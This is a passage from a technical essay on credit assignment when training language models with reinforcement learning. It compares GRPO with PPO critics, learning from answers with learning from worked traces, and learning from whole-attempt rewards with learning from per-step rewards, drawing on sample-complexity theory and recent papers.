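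They also trained a model with 3 billion parameters on school word problems chained together so that each answer fed into the next. Training only on chains of five, which the model solved 3.6% of the time, brought no improvement on long chains. The model solved 83% of single problems, so it would have solved 69% of chains of two if it succeeded on each problem independently. It solved 35%, so the ten-step example is too optimistic for chains like these.

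A longer task makes the update noisier even when the pass rate stays the same. The update weights every step by the same $R-b$, so steps that made no difference still receive random updates, and the noise from these adds up. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) calculates that this part of the variance grows roughly in proportion to the number of turns. This is much slower than the exponential growth from a falling pass rate, but both usually occur in long tasks.

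### What a learned critic adds

Before GRPO, the standard method for language models was *proximal policy optimisation*, or PPO. It trains a second network, the *critic*, to predict the value at every token. The critic is usually a copy of the language model that outputs one number instead of text. If $V_t$ is its prediction before step $t$, and the prediction after the last step is replaced by the actual reward, PPO estimates the advantage as

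$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}\lambda^l\,(V_{t+1+l}-V_{t+l}),$$

with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At $\lambda=0$, a step's credit is the change in predicted success from before it to after it, which is Sutton's temporal difference. At $\lambda=1$, everything in between cancels and leaves $R-V_t$.

Suppose the ten-step system gets six steps right, goes wrong at the seventh and fails. A perfect critic would produce the following credits:

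| Method | Step 1 | Step 6 | Step 7 (the error) | Steps 8 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One baseline for the whole attempt | −0.107 | −0.107 | −0.107 | −0.107 |
| Perfect critic, $\lambda=1$ | −0.107 | −0.328 | −0.410 | 0 |
| Perfect critic, $\lambda=0$ | +0.027 | +0.082 | −0.410 | 0 |

The last row is the only one in which the correct steps get positive credit and the error gets negative credit. At $\lambda=1$, a common setting in this kind of training, even a perfect critic gives negative credit to the correct steps before the error. The critic then reduces the noise in the update but doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones within this attempt.

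Real critics are far from perfect. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, compared a critic's predictions with success rates that they measured by finishing the same partial attempts many times. The measured rates often jumped or fell sharply between neighbouring steps while the predictions hardly moved. *TPPO* (2026) also found that standard critics fail to track such changes. Part of the cause lies in how the critic learns. At $\lambda=1$ its target is the final reward at every one of the $T$ tokens in an attempt, and its average squared error splits into

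$$\frac1T\sum_t(V_t-R)^2=(\bar V-R)^2+\frac1T\sum_t(V_t-\bar V)^2.$$

The second term penalises any variation in the critic's predictions within the attempt. With unlimited data, the true values would still give the lowest error, because different attempts pass through similar situations and end differently. With limited data, the critic can easily get fairly low error by predicting the same value throughout an attempt. When Li and colleagues trained the critic at only three well-separated positions per attempt, its error fell by between 11% and 36%, depending on how far into the attempt they measured it, and the resulting policy also improved.

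A poor critic can be worse than none. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, showed that a critic lowers the noise only if its errors vary less than the true values do from one situation to another. Early in training on a box-pushing puzzle, their critic failed this test for about 150 updates. PPO still beat GRPO on all three multi-turn tasks, including by 61% to 23% on a game of crossing a frozen lake, but on competition mathematics it was slightly behind, 37.3% to 37.9%. A method that switched between PPO's and GRPO's baselines, using whichever was less noisy at the time, did best on all four tasks. The models had 3 or 7 billion parameters, and the scores are the best each method reached during training.

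A critic also doubles the memory and computation that training needs, according to Mishra and colleagues. *Le Critique* (2026) says language-model training moved to methods like GRPO because of this burden and because critics were poorly fitted. However, in *S3AC* (2026), a critic kept a 35-billion-parameter model performing well with only one attempt per problem, while the critic-free methods in the same test improved at first and then declined.

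### Why uniform credit still works

*TACO* (2026) describes what uniform credit does to an agent's tool calls. A call that contributed nothing becomes more likely whenever the attempt succeeds, and a good call becomes less likely whenever a later one spoils the answer. Both happen constantly, but a useless call appears in failures as well as successes, so its increases and decreases cancel out over many attempts. A good call still becomes more likely overall, because attempts that include it succeed more often than attempts that use the alternatives.

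A habit that has no effect on the answer gets zero credit on average, even if it tends to accompany success. Suppose a model often writes "as expected" when a solution is going well. The phrase will appear mostly in successful attempts, so a simple tally would give it credit. The policy gradient instead compares the phrase with what else the model might have written at the same point, where the solution was going equally well. The model's choice among these options is random, like a coin toss in a controlled experiment, so on average the comparison measures only the phrase's own effect on the answer.

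Averaging also works across problems. The 3,200 attempts in the thirty-step calculation concern one step of one problem, but a network does not store steps separately for each problem. A habit such as checking the sign after moving a term to the other side of an equation comes up in thousands of problems, and the attempts at all of them provide evidence about whether it helps. Chance successes and mistakes in the other steps differ from one problem to the next, so their effects tend to average out.

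Some of the averaging takes place inside a single group. Mishra and colleagues conclude that GRPO gives credit between attempts but none within them, which is true of any one attempt. But when several attempts begin with the same words, the updates to that shared opening add up, and the total depends on the average reward of the attempts that share it. In *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, Sullivan and Koller (2025) proved that, under mild assumptions, this is equivalent to scoring the opening as a separate step. They found shared openings in all but twelve of 6,700 groups of six attempts. That count overstates the effect because it includes groups where only some of the attempts share a few opening words, but the overlaps grew longer as training went on.

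In one of Sullivan and Koller's examples, three of six attempts share an opening and earn 1, 0 and 0, while the other three earn 0.5 each. The shared opening averages 0.33 against a group mean of 0.42, so GRPO makes it less likely, even though the best attempt began with it. Sullivan and Koller treat this as a flaw. Their correction divides each adjustment by the number of attempts that share the opening, and it scored higher than standard GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons. By the definition of advantage, however, GRPO is right to make the opening less likely, because the current system gets worse results when it continues from there, although the opening might be the best choice for a better system.

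## How many more examples are needed when only the answer is shown

Averaging over many examples can make up for giving every step the same credit. One way to measure how many more examples a learner needs without the steps is to give two learners the same problems, showing one only the answers and the other worked traces. This comparison doesn't cover rewards for individual steps in a learner's own attempts.

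### Story questions with and without the relevant sentences

*Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) introduced the bAbI tasks, twenty kinds of question about short stories like the one about Sam's apple. A program generates the stories by simulating a small world, typically with four characters, six places and three objects. It can therefore record which sentences each answer depends on. In one story, John picks up an apple, goes to the office, goes to the kitchen and drops the apple. The question asks where the apple was before the kitchen. The answer is "office", which depends on the first three sentences.

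Weston and colleagues marked these sentences for their Memory Network during training but not testing. With 1,000 training questions of each kind, the network's average error was 6.7%. Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained a differentiable pipeline on answers alone, and with the same number of questions its average error was 12.4% (12.6% in the text of their paper). With 10,000 questions of each kind, the errors were 3.2% and 4.2%, respectively.

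The gap widens with the number of sentences that an answer depends on. These are the error rates when each system trains on one kind of question at a time:

| Training | One sentence | Two sentences | Three sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked sentences, 1,000 questions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Answers only, 1,000 questions | 0.0% | 8.3% | 40.3% |
| Answers only, 10,000 questions | 0.0% | 0.3% | 9.3% |
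| Answers only, 10,000 questions, larger model | 0.0% | 0.3% | 2.1% |

When the training data marked the sentences each answer depended on, the Memory Network needed 250 training questions to reach 95% accuracy on one-sentence questions and 500 on questions that depended on two or three sentences. The standard version of the answers-only system was still below 95% on three-sentence questions after 10,000 training questions, twenty times as many.

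More data largely made up for the missing marks. The standard answers-only system had an average error of 6.6% when trained on 10,000 questions of each kind, almost the same as the Memory Network's error with 1,000. In many stories it also learned which sentences mattered without the marks. For a question about where the milk was, it put 88% of its weight in the first look-up on "John took the milk there", and all of its weight in the third on "John moved to the hallway".

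However, the two systems differ in more than their supervision. The 12.4% comes from training on all twenty kinds of question together, while the 6.7% comes from training on each kind separately. Training both systems on each kind separately gives errors of 13.9% and 6.7%, and training both on all kinds together gives 12.4% and about 8%. The 4.2% comes from the larger model, which has an extra non-linear operation after each look-up. Keeping the best of ten training runs probably also makes learning from answers look more reliable than it was.

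The design of the network can matter as much as the supervision. The original Memory Network could make only two look-ups, and it got 20% of three-sentence questions right even though it had trained on marked sentences. The average error rates include two kinds of question, about relative positions and about finding a path, that neither system could learn from 1,000 examples. Excluding them, the average error with 1,000 examples is 1.9% with marked sentences and 6.6% without, a larger ratio than in the full averages.

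Sukhbaatar and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison when they trained a Memory Network without the marks, choosing sentences by a rule of thumb instead. The first sentence had to share a word with the question, and the second had to share a word with the first and with the answer. The average error was 40.2% with 1,000 questions of each kind and 39.2% with 10,000. Ten times as much data hardly helped, presumably because the rule still selected the wrong sentences. The rule is a crude substitute for the marks, so this result exaggerates how much a good method loses without them.

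### Sample complexity and the VC dimension

Experiments like these give one number for one pair of systems, whereas learning theory studies how many examples any learner would need. The *sample complexity* $m(\varepsilon,\delta)$ is the smallest number of random examples that guarantees, with probability at least $1-\delta$, an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on new problems from the same source.

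The simplest case is a learner that chooses among $N$ candidate rules, one of which is exactly right, and keeps any rule that fits all its examples. Take a rule that is wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of problems. It fits one random example with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, and it fits $m$ of them with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are fewer than $N$ such rules, so the probability that any of them survives is below $Ne^{-\varepsilon m}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives

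$$m=\frac{\ln N+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For 1,000 rules, an error of 5% and a confidence of 95%, this comes to 199 examples. For a million rules it comes to only 337, because the number of examples grows with the logarithm of the number of rules.

Many useful classes contain infinitely many rules, so the *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is used instead of a count. It is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible combination of yes and no. For example, rules of the form "yes if the number is at least $c$" can give the number 3 either label, but no value of $c$ gives yes for 3 and no for 7. The same problem arises for any two numbers, so the VC dimension is 1, even though there are infinitely many values of $c$. Rules of the form "yes if the number lies between $a$ and $b$" have a VC dimension of 2.

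The dimension matters because of what it implies about guessing. If the rules can label $d$ inputs in every combination, then knowing the labels of all but one of those inputs reveals nothing about the last. Up to a constant factor, the best learner needs

$$\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

examples for a class with VC dimension $d$.

### A rule that writes one token at a time

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) applied these ideas to reasoning in steps. In its model, a rule $f$ takes a string of tokens and adds one token to the end, then repeats this on the longer string for $T$ steps in total. The last token is the answer. The same $f$ produces every token, just as a language model uses the same weights throughout.

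Suppose the rule is "write 1 if the last two digits differ, and 0 if they are the same". The prompt 01 becomes 011, then 0110, then 01101. The trace is the three new digits, 1, 0, 1, and the answer is the last of them, 1. A learner trained on answers sees only the prompt and the final 1, while a learner trained on traces sees all three new digits. Both are tested only on the final answer.

A trace of $T$ steps is really $T$ ordinary examples of the rule. The one above states that 1 follows 01, that 0 follows 011, and that 1 follows 0110. With $m$ traces, the learner has labels for $mT$ known strings. A standard result called Sauer's lemma states that rules with VC dimension $d$ can label $k$ strings in at most about $k^d$ different ways, so the learner is in effect choosing among about $(mT)^d$ candidates. The logarithm of that number is

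$$d\,(\ln m+\ln T).$$

With answers only, the learner doesn't know which strings the rule passed through. With two possible tokens, up to $2^T$ different strings might follow each prompt. The effective number of candidates could then be as large as $(m\,2^T)^d$, and its logarithm is

$$d\,(\ln m+T\ln 2).$$

For a reasoning process of 1,000 steps, $\ln T$ is about 7 and $T\ln 2$ is about 693. These are upper limits, but Joshi and colleagues proved that some classes do require a number of examples proportional to $T$. Given fewer than $dT/2$ answers, any learner will probably still be wrong on at least a quarter of problems for some rule in such a class.

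If the class of next-token rules is finite, the formula for the number of examples doesn't depend on the length of the reasoning. A thousand rules produce at most a thousand ways of getting from prompts to answers, however many steps each rule takes, so 199 answers are still enough for 5% error. Any real network belongs to a finite class, because a computer stores its weights to limited precision. But this helps little in practice, because a model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each has $2^{128\text{ billion}}$ possible settings, for which the formula gives about 1.8 trillion examples.

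All of this depends on every step using the same rule. If each step had its own rule, there would be $T$ rules to learn, and the number of examples needed would grow in proportion to $T$ even with complete traces.

### When the length of the reasoning matters

Joshi and colleagues left open what happens between the extremes. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, answered most of the question. With traces, the number of examples does not have to grow with $T$ at all, provided the class has a finite VC dimension. With answers only, it can stay constant, grow in proportion to $T$, or follow almost any pattern in between. (The pattern must never fall as $T$ grows, and the number for two lengths combined can't exceed the sum of the numbers for each.)

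Their proof for the answer-only case uses rules that each contain a hidden infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. If the prompt matches the beginning of the sequence, the rule outputs the next digit, and otherwise it outputs 0. This class has a VC dimension of only 1, because a rule can output 1 only after a prompt that matches its sequence, and that prompt determines what the rule outputs after any shorter prompt that forms its beginning.

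Suppose the secret sequence begins with three 0s, the digits after that are unknown, and the rule takes three steps.

| Prompt | Trace | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 4th digit | 4th digit |
| 00 | 0, 4th digit, 5th digit | 5th digit |
| 000 | 4th digit, 5th digit, 6th digit | 6th digit |

Each answer reveals one unknown digit, which doesn't help with the other two prompts. The trace for 000 reveals all three digits, so one example is enough to answer every question.

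The same thing happens on a larger scale. Suppose the sequence begins with 100 zeros and continues with coin tosses, the rule takes 100 steps, and prompts are chosen at random from the 100 strings of 1 to 100 zeros. A learner that sees only answers has to guess on every prompt it hasn't seen, so it needs about 230 examples to bring its average error down to 5%. A learner that sees traces can answer every prompt up to the longest it has seen, so it needs about 9. With 1,000 steps and 1,000 prompts, the two learners need about 2,300 and 9 examples.

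Hanneke and colleagues got the other growth rates by restricting which positions in the sequence can hold a 1. If only positions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on can hold a 1 (apart from a shift of the whole pattern), 10,000 steps can reach at most 100 unknown digits, and the number of examples grows with the square root of $T$. If only positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on can hold a 1, 10,000 steps can reach 14 unknown digits. In these constructions, the number of examples needed depends on how many separate unknowns the hidden steps bring into the answers, rather than on the number of steps.

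I think this is the most useful idea in the theory, although nobody has shown how to measure it for a language model. Long multiplication reuses a few facts, so a longer calculation adds little that is new, whereas a history question that depends on a different obscure fact at each step adds a new unknown with each one. Hanneke and colleagues also proved that no single measure of a class of the kind learning theorists normally use can both identify every case of slower-than-linear growth and give a useful limit on it.

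Longer traces don't require more examples here because one fixed rule writes every step, so a learner that has found the rule gets every step right. If a wrong rule would make a mistake somewhere in its trace on 5% of problems, each training trace has a 5% chance of exposing it, whether the trace has ten steps or ten thousand. In the ten-step system, by contrast, the steps go wrong independently, so the system fails more often with each step added.

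That argument isn't enough for infinite classes, because there are too many wrong rules to add up. Hanneke and colleagues instead showed that one can reconstruct all the training traces from a small subset of them, whose size doesn't depend on $T$. The reconstruction takes a vote among several rules, each fitted to a few traces from the subset. A predictor that depends on so few examples is unlikely to fit the rest by luck.

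Their upper bound on the number of traces needed includes an extra factor that can grow exponentially with the VC dimension. Li (2026) removed this factor in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*. With two possible tokens, learning to write an entire trace correctly takes as many examples, up to a constant factor, as learning to write one token. With more tokens, a related dimension replaces the VC dimension, and the number of examples still doesn't depend on the trace's length.

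Li's method has to consider every trace the class could generate, and start again for each new question, so it is far too slow to use. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, matched its rate for two tokens with a much simpler method. They train several copies of the learner on random resamples of the traces and let the copies vote on each token. In the worst case, a single rule that fits all the training traces needs more examples by a factor of $\log T$, because it has to be right at every step. The copies tend to make mistakes at different steps, so when one is wrong, the others can outvote it.

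For traces of 10,000 tokens and 95% confidence, this method requires 19 copies, but the constant in the proof is at least 87,000. These theorems describe how the number of examples grows and are of almost no use for estimating how many a real project would need.

### How much one trace reveals

For a finite class, Joshi and colleagues' formula gives the same number of examples with or without traces. The formula must miss some of the difference between the two cases, since a trace may expose a wrong rule much sooner than an answer does.

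Suppose a machine passes inspection only if all ten checks succeed. Rule A, the correct one, uses all ten, while rule B ignores the first. Each check succeeds half the time, independently of the others. The two rules give different verdicts only when the first check fails and the other nine succeed, which happens once in 1,024 inspections. Now suppose each rule also produces a trace that records, after each check, whether every check the rule uses has succeeded so far. Whenever the first check fails, rule A's trace starts with "no" and rule B's starts with "yes", so the traces differ in half of all inspections.

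To have a 95% chance of ruling out rule B, a learner needs 5 traces or 3,067 verdicts.

The number of examples a trace saves depends on what it contains and how accurate the learner has to be. If the trace only listed the results of the ten checks, it would look the same under both rules, and the learner would still need 3,067 examples. Rule B is wrong less than 0.1% of the time, so a learner that is allowed an error of 1% does not need to rule it out.

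Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, turned this comparison into a general measure (CoT is short for "chain of thought"). For two rules $g$ and $h$, they define

$$I(g,h)=-\ln \Pr[\text{same trace and same answer}],$$

where the probability is over random problems. If the rules always match, $I$ is zero, and if they never match, it is infinite. For rules A and B it is $-\ln(1/2)=0.69$. The *CoT information* at error level $\varepsilon$, written $I(\varepsilon)$, is the smallest value of $I(h_*,h)$, where $h_*$ is the correct rule and $h$ is any rule in the class that gives wrong answers on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of problems. It measures how easily traces expose the bad rule that is hardest to catch.

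The formula for the number of examples then changes in one place. A bad rule matches one random example, trace and answer together, with probability at most $e^{-I(\varepsilon)}$, and it matches $m$ of them with probability at most $e^{-mI(\varepsilon)}$. With answers only, the corresponding limit was $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Adding up over $N$ rules as before gives

$$m=\frac{\ln N+\ln(1/\delta)}{I(\varepsilon)}.$$

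This changes $d/\varepsilon$ to $d/I(\varepsilon)$, where $d$ is the size of the class, here $\ln N$. Two rules can't match on both trace and answer more often than they match on the answer, so $I(\varepsilon)$ is never smaller than $\varepsilon$. One trace is worth roughly $I(\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ answers. Altabaa and colleagues also proved that with fewer than $\ln(1/\delta)/I(\varepsilon)$ traces, there is a probability of at least $\delta$ that some bad rule fits everything the learner has seen.

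They tested the measure on finite automata. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between a few internal states according to a fixed table, and accepts the string if it finishes in a particular state. The answer is whether it accepts, and the trace is the list of states it visits. They chose a correct automaton at random and gave the learner random strings of ten symbols. The measure predicted that a learner that had to make no errors would need about 600 times as many examples without traces as with them. In simulations with 500 trials for each number of examples, the factor was between 100 and 1,000.

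These automata are close to an ideal case for traces because the whole rule is a small table and every state in the trace reveals one of its entries. A yes-or-no answer depends on many entries and doesn't identify any of them. The predicted saving grew rapidly with the length of the string, since a longer string uses more of the table. When Altabaa and colleagues showed only the beginning of each trace, the early states provided most of the benefit and later ones added less and less.

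The saving was far smaller in their other test, where each rule writes a 0 or a 1 depending on a weighted sum of the last eight digits, with weights of −1, 0 or 1, and repeats this for 16 steps. Any rule in this class that gives wrong answers does so on at least 5% of problems, so it can be ruled out fairly quickly from answers alone. The CoT information was about 0.32. By the formulas above, 37 traces or 236 answers are enough to find, with 95% confidence, a rule that makes no errors. The predicted saving was therefore about sixfold, and the simulations showed about a fivefold one.

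Counting examples overstates the advantage of traces, because each trace contains more labels than an answer alone. In the second test, a trace shows 16 digits where an answer shows one, so a learner that needs a fifth as many examples with traces still uses about three times as many labelled digits. For the automata, a trace with its answer has 11 labels instead of one, so a 600-fold saving in examples is about a 55-fold saving in labels. If people write the traces, and the effort grows with the number of steps, traces would be well worth paying for in the first test but not in the second.

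### Unsuitable traces and the cost of finding the rule

Traces are guaranteed not to hurt only when some rule in the class reproduces both the traces and the answers exactly. Altabaa and colleagues describe a class that contains a rule with perfect answers but no rule that can reproduce any of the traces. A learner that tries to match each trace and answer together scores every rule zero, so it can't identify the good one, whereas a learner that ignores the traces can find it with the usual number of examples. This may partly explain why Morris and colleagues' 13-number update learned less from worked solutions than from rewards.

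The theory also assumes that each problem has exactly one correct trace, and the proofs for learning from traces count any departure from it as an error. But a mathematical theorem can have many valid proofs, and people can word each proof in many ways. Hanneke and colleagues mention this as a reason to extend the theory, and say that their present methods don't cover it. The theorems also assume that the test problems come from the same source as the training problems and take the same number of steps, so they don't apply to a pupil who learns to add three-digit numbers and then faces ten-digit ones.

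A sufficient number of examples doesn't guarantee that a computer can find the rule in a reasonable time. Joshi and colleagues studied rules like those in the second simulation, which use a weighted sum of the last $d$ digits, but allowed any weights. About $d^2$ examples are enough to learn such a rule from answers alone, however many steps the rule takes, so hiding the steps increases the number of examples needed by only a limited amount.

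The difference in computing time is much larger. With traces, each digit gives one inequality that the weights must satisfy, and linear programming, a standard method, can efficiently find weights that satisfy them all. With answers only, the intermediate digits are unknown and depend on the weights being learned. Joshi and colleagues proved that no method can learn these rules from answers in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, unless certain threshold circuits are much easier to learn than computer scientists believe. An efficient way to learn those circuits would also break RSA encryption. Joshi and colleagues call this gap in computing time "perhaps the biggest advantage" of training on traces.

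## When scoring whole attempts is as good as scoring steps

Worked traces show a learner correct steps that it did not write. A trainer can instead score each step of the learner's own attempts. These scores give more detail than a single score for the whole attempt, but they are less obviously worth the effort than worked traces.

The usual argument for scoring steps is that learning from totals seems to require exponentially more data as tasks get longer. Suppose a task has ten steps with two options at each, which makes 20 options but 1,024 possible attempts. With step rewards, a learner only has to see each option a few times to know which is better at every step. With totals, the learner seems to need examples of whole attempts, because each total belongs to a whole attempt. A thirty-step version has only 60 options but more than a billion possible attempts.

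Jia and colleagues proved that this argument fails for a large class of problems. Their method is least squares, which *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (2020) had already applied to a narrower class. It looks for the step rewards whose sums come closest to the observed totals:

$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h^i,a_h^i)-R_i\Big)^2 .$$

Here $R_i$ is the total for attempt $i$, $n$ is the number of recorded attempts, and $\mathcal R$ is a set of candidate reward functions chosen in advance.

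Take a task with two steps, where the first is A or B and the second is C or D:

| First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | D | 0.5 |
| B | C | 0.6 |
| B | D | 0.2 |
| A | C | not recorded |

The two attempts that begin with B show that C is worth 0.4 more than D. Since A followed by D earns 0.5, A followed by C must earn 0.9, which makes it the best attempt even though it is not among the recorded ones.

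The table does not fully determine the step rewards. Rewards of 0.4 for A, 0.1 for B, 0.5 for C and 0.1 for D fit it, but so do 0.3, 0, 0.6 and 0.2. Both sets predict 0.9 for the missing attempt, so the prediction does not depend on which set is correct. In the ten-step task, every total depends on 11 numbers: the total for one attempt, and the difference in reward between the two options at each step. If the totals are exact, 11 well-chosen attempts are enough to predict the totals of all 1,024.

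The learner still needs a record of the steps. Zhuo, Gupta and Nagarajan (2026) showed in *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback* that if the learner sees only the total score for each attempt, and not what happened at each step, its losses unavoidably grow exponentially with the number of steps.

### Two kinds of coverage

The learner has data from one policy, $\mu$, and wants to judge another policy, $\pi$, that might be better. *Coverage* describes how well the data represent the situations that $\pi$ would meet. Write $d^\pi$ for the probability of something happening under $\pi$. There are two ways to compare the policies:

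$$C_{\text{traj}}=\sup_{\tau}\frac{d^{\pi}(\tau)}{d^{\mu}(\tau)},\qquad C_{\text{sa}}=\max_{h}\,\sup_{s_h,a_h}\frac{d^{\pi}(s_h,a_h)}{d^{\mu}(s_h,a_h)}.$$

*Trajectory coverage*, $C_{\text{traj}}$, is the largest ratio for any complete attempt, and *state-action coverage*, $C_{\text{sa}}$, is the largest ratio for any single step in its situation. High numbers mean poor coverage. If $\mu$ chooses between two options by coin toss at each of ten steps and $\pi$ always takes the better one, $\mu$ takes each of those better options half as often as $\pi$, so $C_{\text{sa}}=2$. On average, $\mu$ produces $\pi$'s whole attempt once in 1,024 tries, so $C_{\text{traj}}=1{,}024$. With thirty steps, $C_{\text{sa}}$ is still 2, while $C_{\text{traj}}$ exceeds a billion.

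Theorem 1 of Jia and colleagues says that the smaller number is the one that matters. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)|\;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}\,\ln(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}} .$$

On the left, $J(\pi)$ is the average total reward that $\pi$ actually earns, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\hat J(\pi)$ is the average total that the fitted step rewards predict. On the right, $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, and $\lesssim$ omits a constant factor.

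To train a new policy, Jia and colleagues split the data in half. They fit step rewards to one half, label the other half with the fitted rewards, and then run any existing algorithm that learns from step rewards on the labeled half. The data must cover every policy that the algorithm might return. A more cautious version, which assumes the worst where data are sparse, needs the data to cover only the best policy.

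The proof shows that errors in the fitted rewards cannot cancel in every recorded total and then add up in a new attempt that combines the steps differently, as they might if one step's reward were 0.3 too high and the next step's 0.3 too low. It considers attempts that pass through the same situation. From there, $\mu$ continues in the same way however it arrived, so every beginning is paired with the same range of endings. If the errors in one beginning came to +0.3 and those in another to −0.3, no ending could cancel both, and the fit would miss some of the recorded totals. So in any situation that $\mu$ often reaches, the errors must be nearly the same for all beginnings, and likewise for all endings. The new policy may reach situations that $\mu$ rarely reached, but at each step it does so at most $C_{\text{sa}}$ times as often as $\mu$ did. These risks add up over the steps instead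 of multiplying, so the bound contains a power of $H$ and not an exponential.

This argument holds only if $\mu$ chooses each step based on the current situation alone. Suppose the person who made the data always followed A with D and B with C. Each step then appears in about half of the attempts, so $C_{\text{sa}}$ is still about 2, but given the totals of 0.5 and 0.6, the value of A followed by C could be anything from 0 to 1. A dataset pooled from several people or models, each with its own consistent habits, could easily have this flaw.

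### What "polynomial in the horizon" permits

The *horizon* is the number of steps, $H$. Jia and colleagues conclude that learning from totals is no harder statistically than learning from step rewards, up to polynomial factors in the horizon. Solving Theorem 1 for the number of attempts needed to bring the error down to $\varepsilon$ gives

$$n\approx\frac{H^{3}\,C_{\text{sa}}\,\ln(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^{2}} .$$

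For ten steps, $C_{\text{sa}}=2$, a million candidate reward functions, 95% confidence and an error of 0.1, this comes to about 3.4 million attempts, ignoring the hidden constant. For 100 steps, it is 3.4 billion. These are upper limits, and easy cases like the table need far fewer. But under a guarantee of this kind, the number of attempts can grow a thousandfold whenever the task becomes ten times longer.

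Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, worked out the true rate of growth. They let each step earn between 0 and 1, so a total can be as high as $H$, and allow the recorded total to be noisy as long as it is right on average. In this setting, learning from totals takes about $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ attempts, and no method can improve on that by more than logarithmic factors. With step rewards, the known minimum is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. If a method using step rewards reaches that minimum, learning from totals takes about $H$ times as many attempts in the worst case, or ten times as many for a ten-step task.

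The extra factor appears even when each step has only two options, transitions between steps are deterministic and $C_{\text{sa}}$ is at most 2, so it comes from combining $H$ rewards into one total. An attempt has $H$ labels with step rewards but only one with a total, so the two methods need about the same number of labels even though totals need more attempts. Using totals saves money only if a total is enough cheaper than a step label to cover the cost of the extra attempts. This can happen when a program checks the answers but people have to judge the steps.

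The thesis *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) finds a slightly smaller gap for a related task, learning to check chains of reasoning. Learning from outcomes takes more labelled examples than learning from step labels, by a factor that grows like $H/\ln H$ for chains of $H$ steps. For 20 steps, the thesis measured a ratio of 6.7, and $H/\ln H$ is also 6.7. The theory fixes the ratio only up to a constant, so such close agreement is partly luck.

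### When the total is not a sum

These results all assume that the total reward is the sum of the step rewards. The ten-step system described earlier succeeds only if every step is right, so its final reward is instead a product of ones and zeros.

Ren and Xie proved that this can ruin learning from outcomes even when state-action coverage is good. Suppose each step has one right and one wrong option, and the data come from a policy that tosses a coin at every step. On average, only one attempt in $2^H$ succeeds, and each failure rules out just one of the $2^H$ combinations. To get within 1/8 of the best success rate, any learner may need at least $2^{H-2}$ attempts, which is 256 for ten steps and 268 million for thirty. If somebody marked each step right or wrong, one attempt would be enough, because if one option is wrong, the other must be right.

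This example is extreme because the policy chooses each step by tossing a coin. A system that gets each step right 80% of the time would succeed at the thirty-step task about once in 800 attempts, rather than once in a billion.

Adding up step scores can also mislead when success depends on their product, so that one wrong step fails the whole attempt. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) illustrates this with a process of 100 steps, each right 99% of the time. An attempt gets 99 steps right on average, but only 37% of attempts get all 100 right. A system trained to raise the sum can therefore produce work that is nearly all correct but usually fails.

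A yes-or-no verdict can also depend on an attempt's total reward without revealing it. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues showed in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (2021) that a learner can manage with one such verdict per attempt if the verdicts follow a formula of a known type. How many attempts it needs depends heavily on the formula. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025), Du, Winnicki and colleagues studied a reviewer who gives a thumbs-up with probability $1/(1+e^{-x})$, where $x$ is the total reward. An attempt with a total of 10 gets a thumbs-up 99.995% of the time and one with a total of 9 gets it 99.988% of the time, so the verdicts barely distinguish them. If the reviewer instead judges each attempt in five segments, a segment worth 2 gets a thumbs-up 88% of the time and a segment worth 1 gets it 73% of the time, a difference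 that is much easier to detect.

Du and colleagues proved that the reward lost during learning contains the factor $\exp(Hr_{\max}/2m)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward a step can earn and $m$ is the number of segments. If $Hr_{\max}$ is 10, this factor is 148 for whole attempts and 2.7 for five segments. But when the reviewer reports each segment's total as a number, cutting the attempt into more segments hardly helps. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends both findings to tasks with too many situations to list, and reports no substantial benefit from choosing where to cut based on what happens in the attempt.

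Du and colleagues reach a more favourable view of numerical totals than Ren and Xie, probably in part because they let the noise in a total build up from small errors at each step, while Ren and Xie let a single label be noisy over its whole range.

### When the state is the whole text so far

Giving every step except the last a reward of zero turns any final verdict into a sum of step rewards. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes language models in this form. The state is all the text so far, each new token extends it, and the reward is zero until the model ends its answer and a verifier returns 1 or 0. Since the last state contains everything the model wrote, the last step's reward can depend on the whole attempt.

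That same fact undoes the benefit of state-action coverage. Only one attempt can lead to a given final state and token, so at the last step

$$d(s_H,a_H)=d(\tau),\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad C_{\text{sa}}=C_{\text{traj}} .$$

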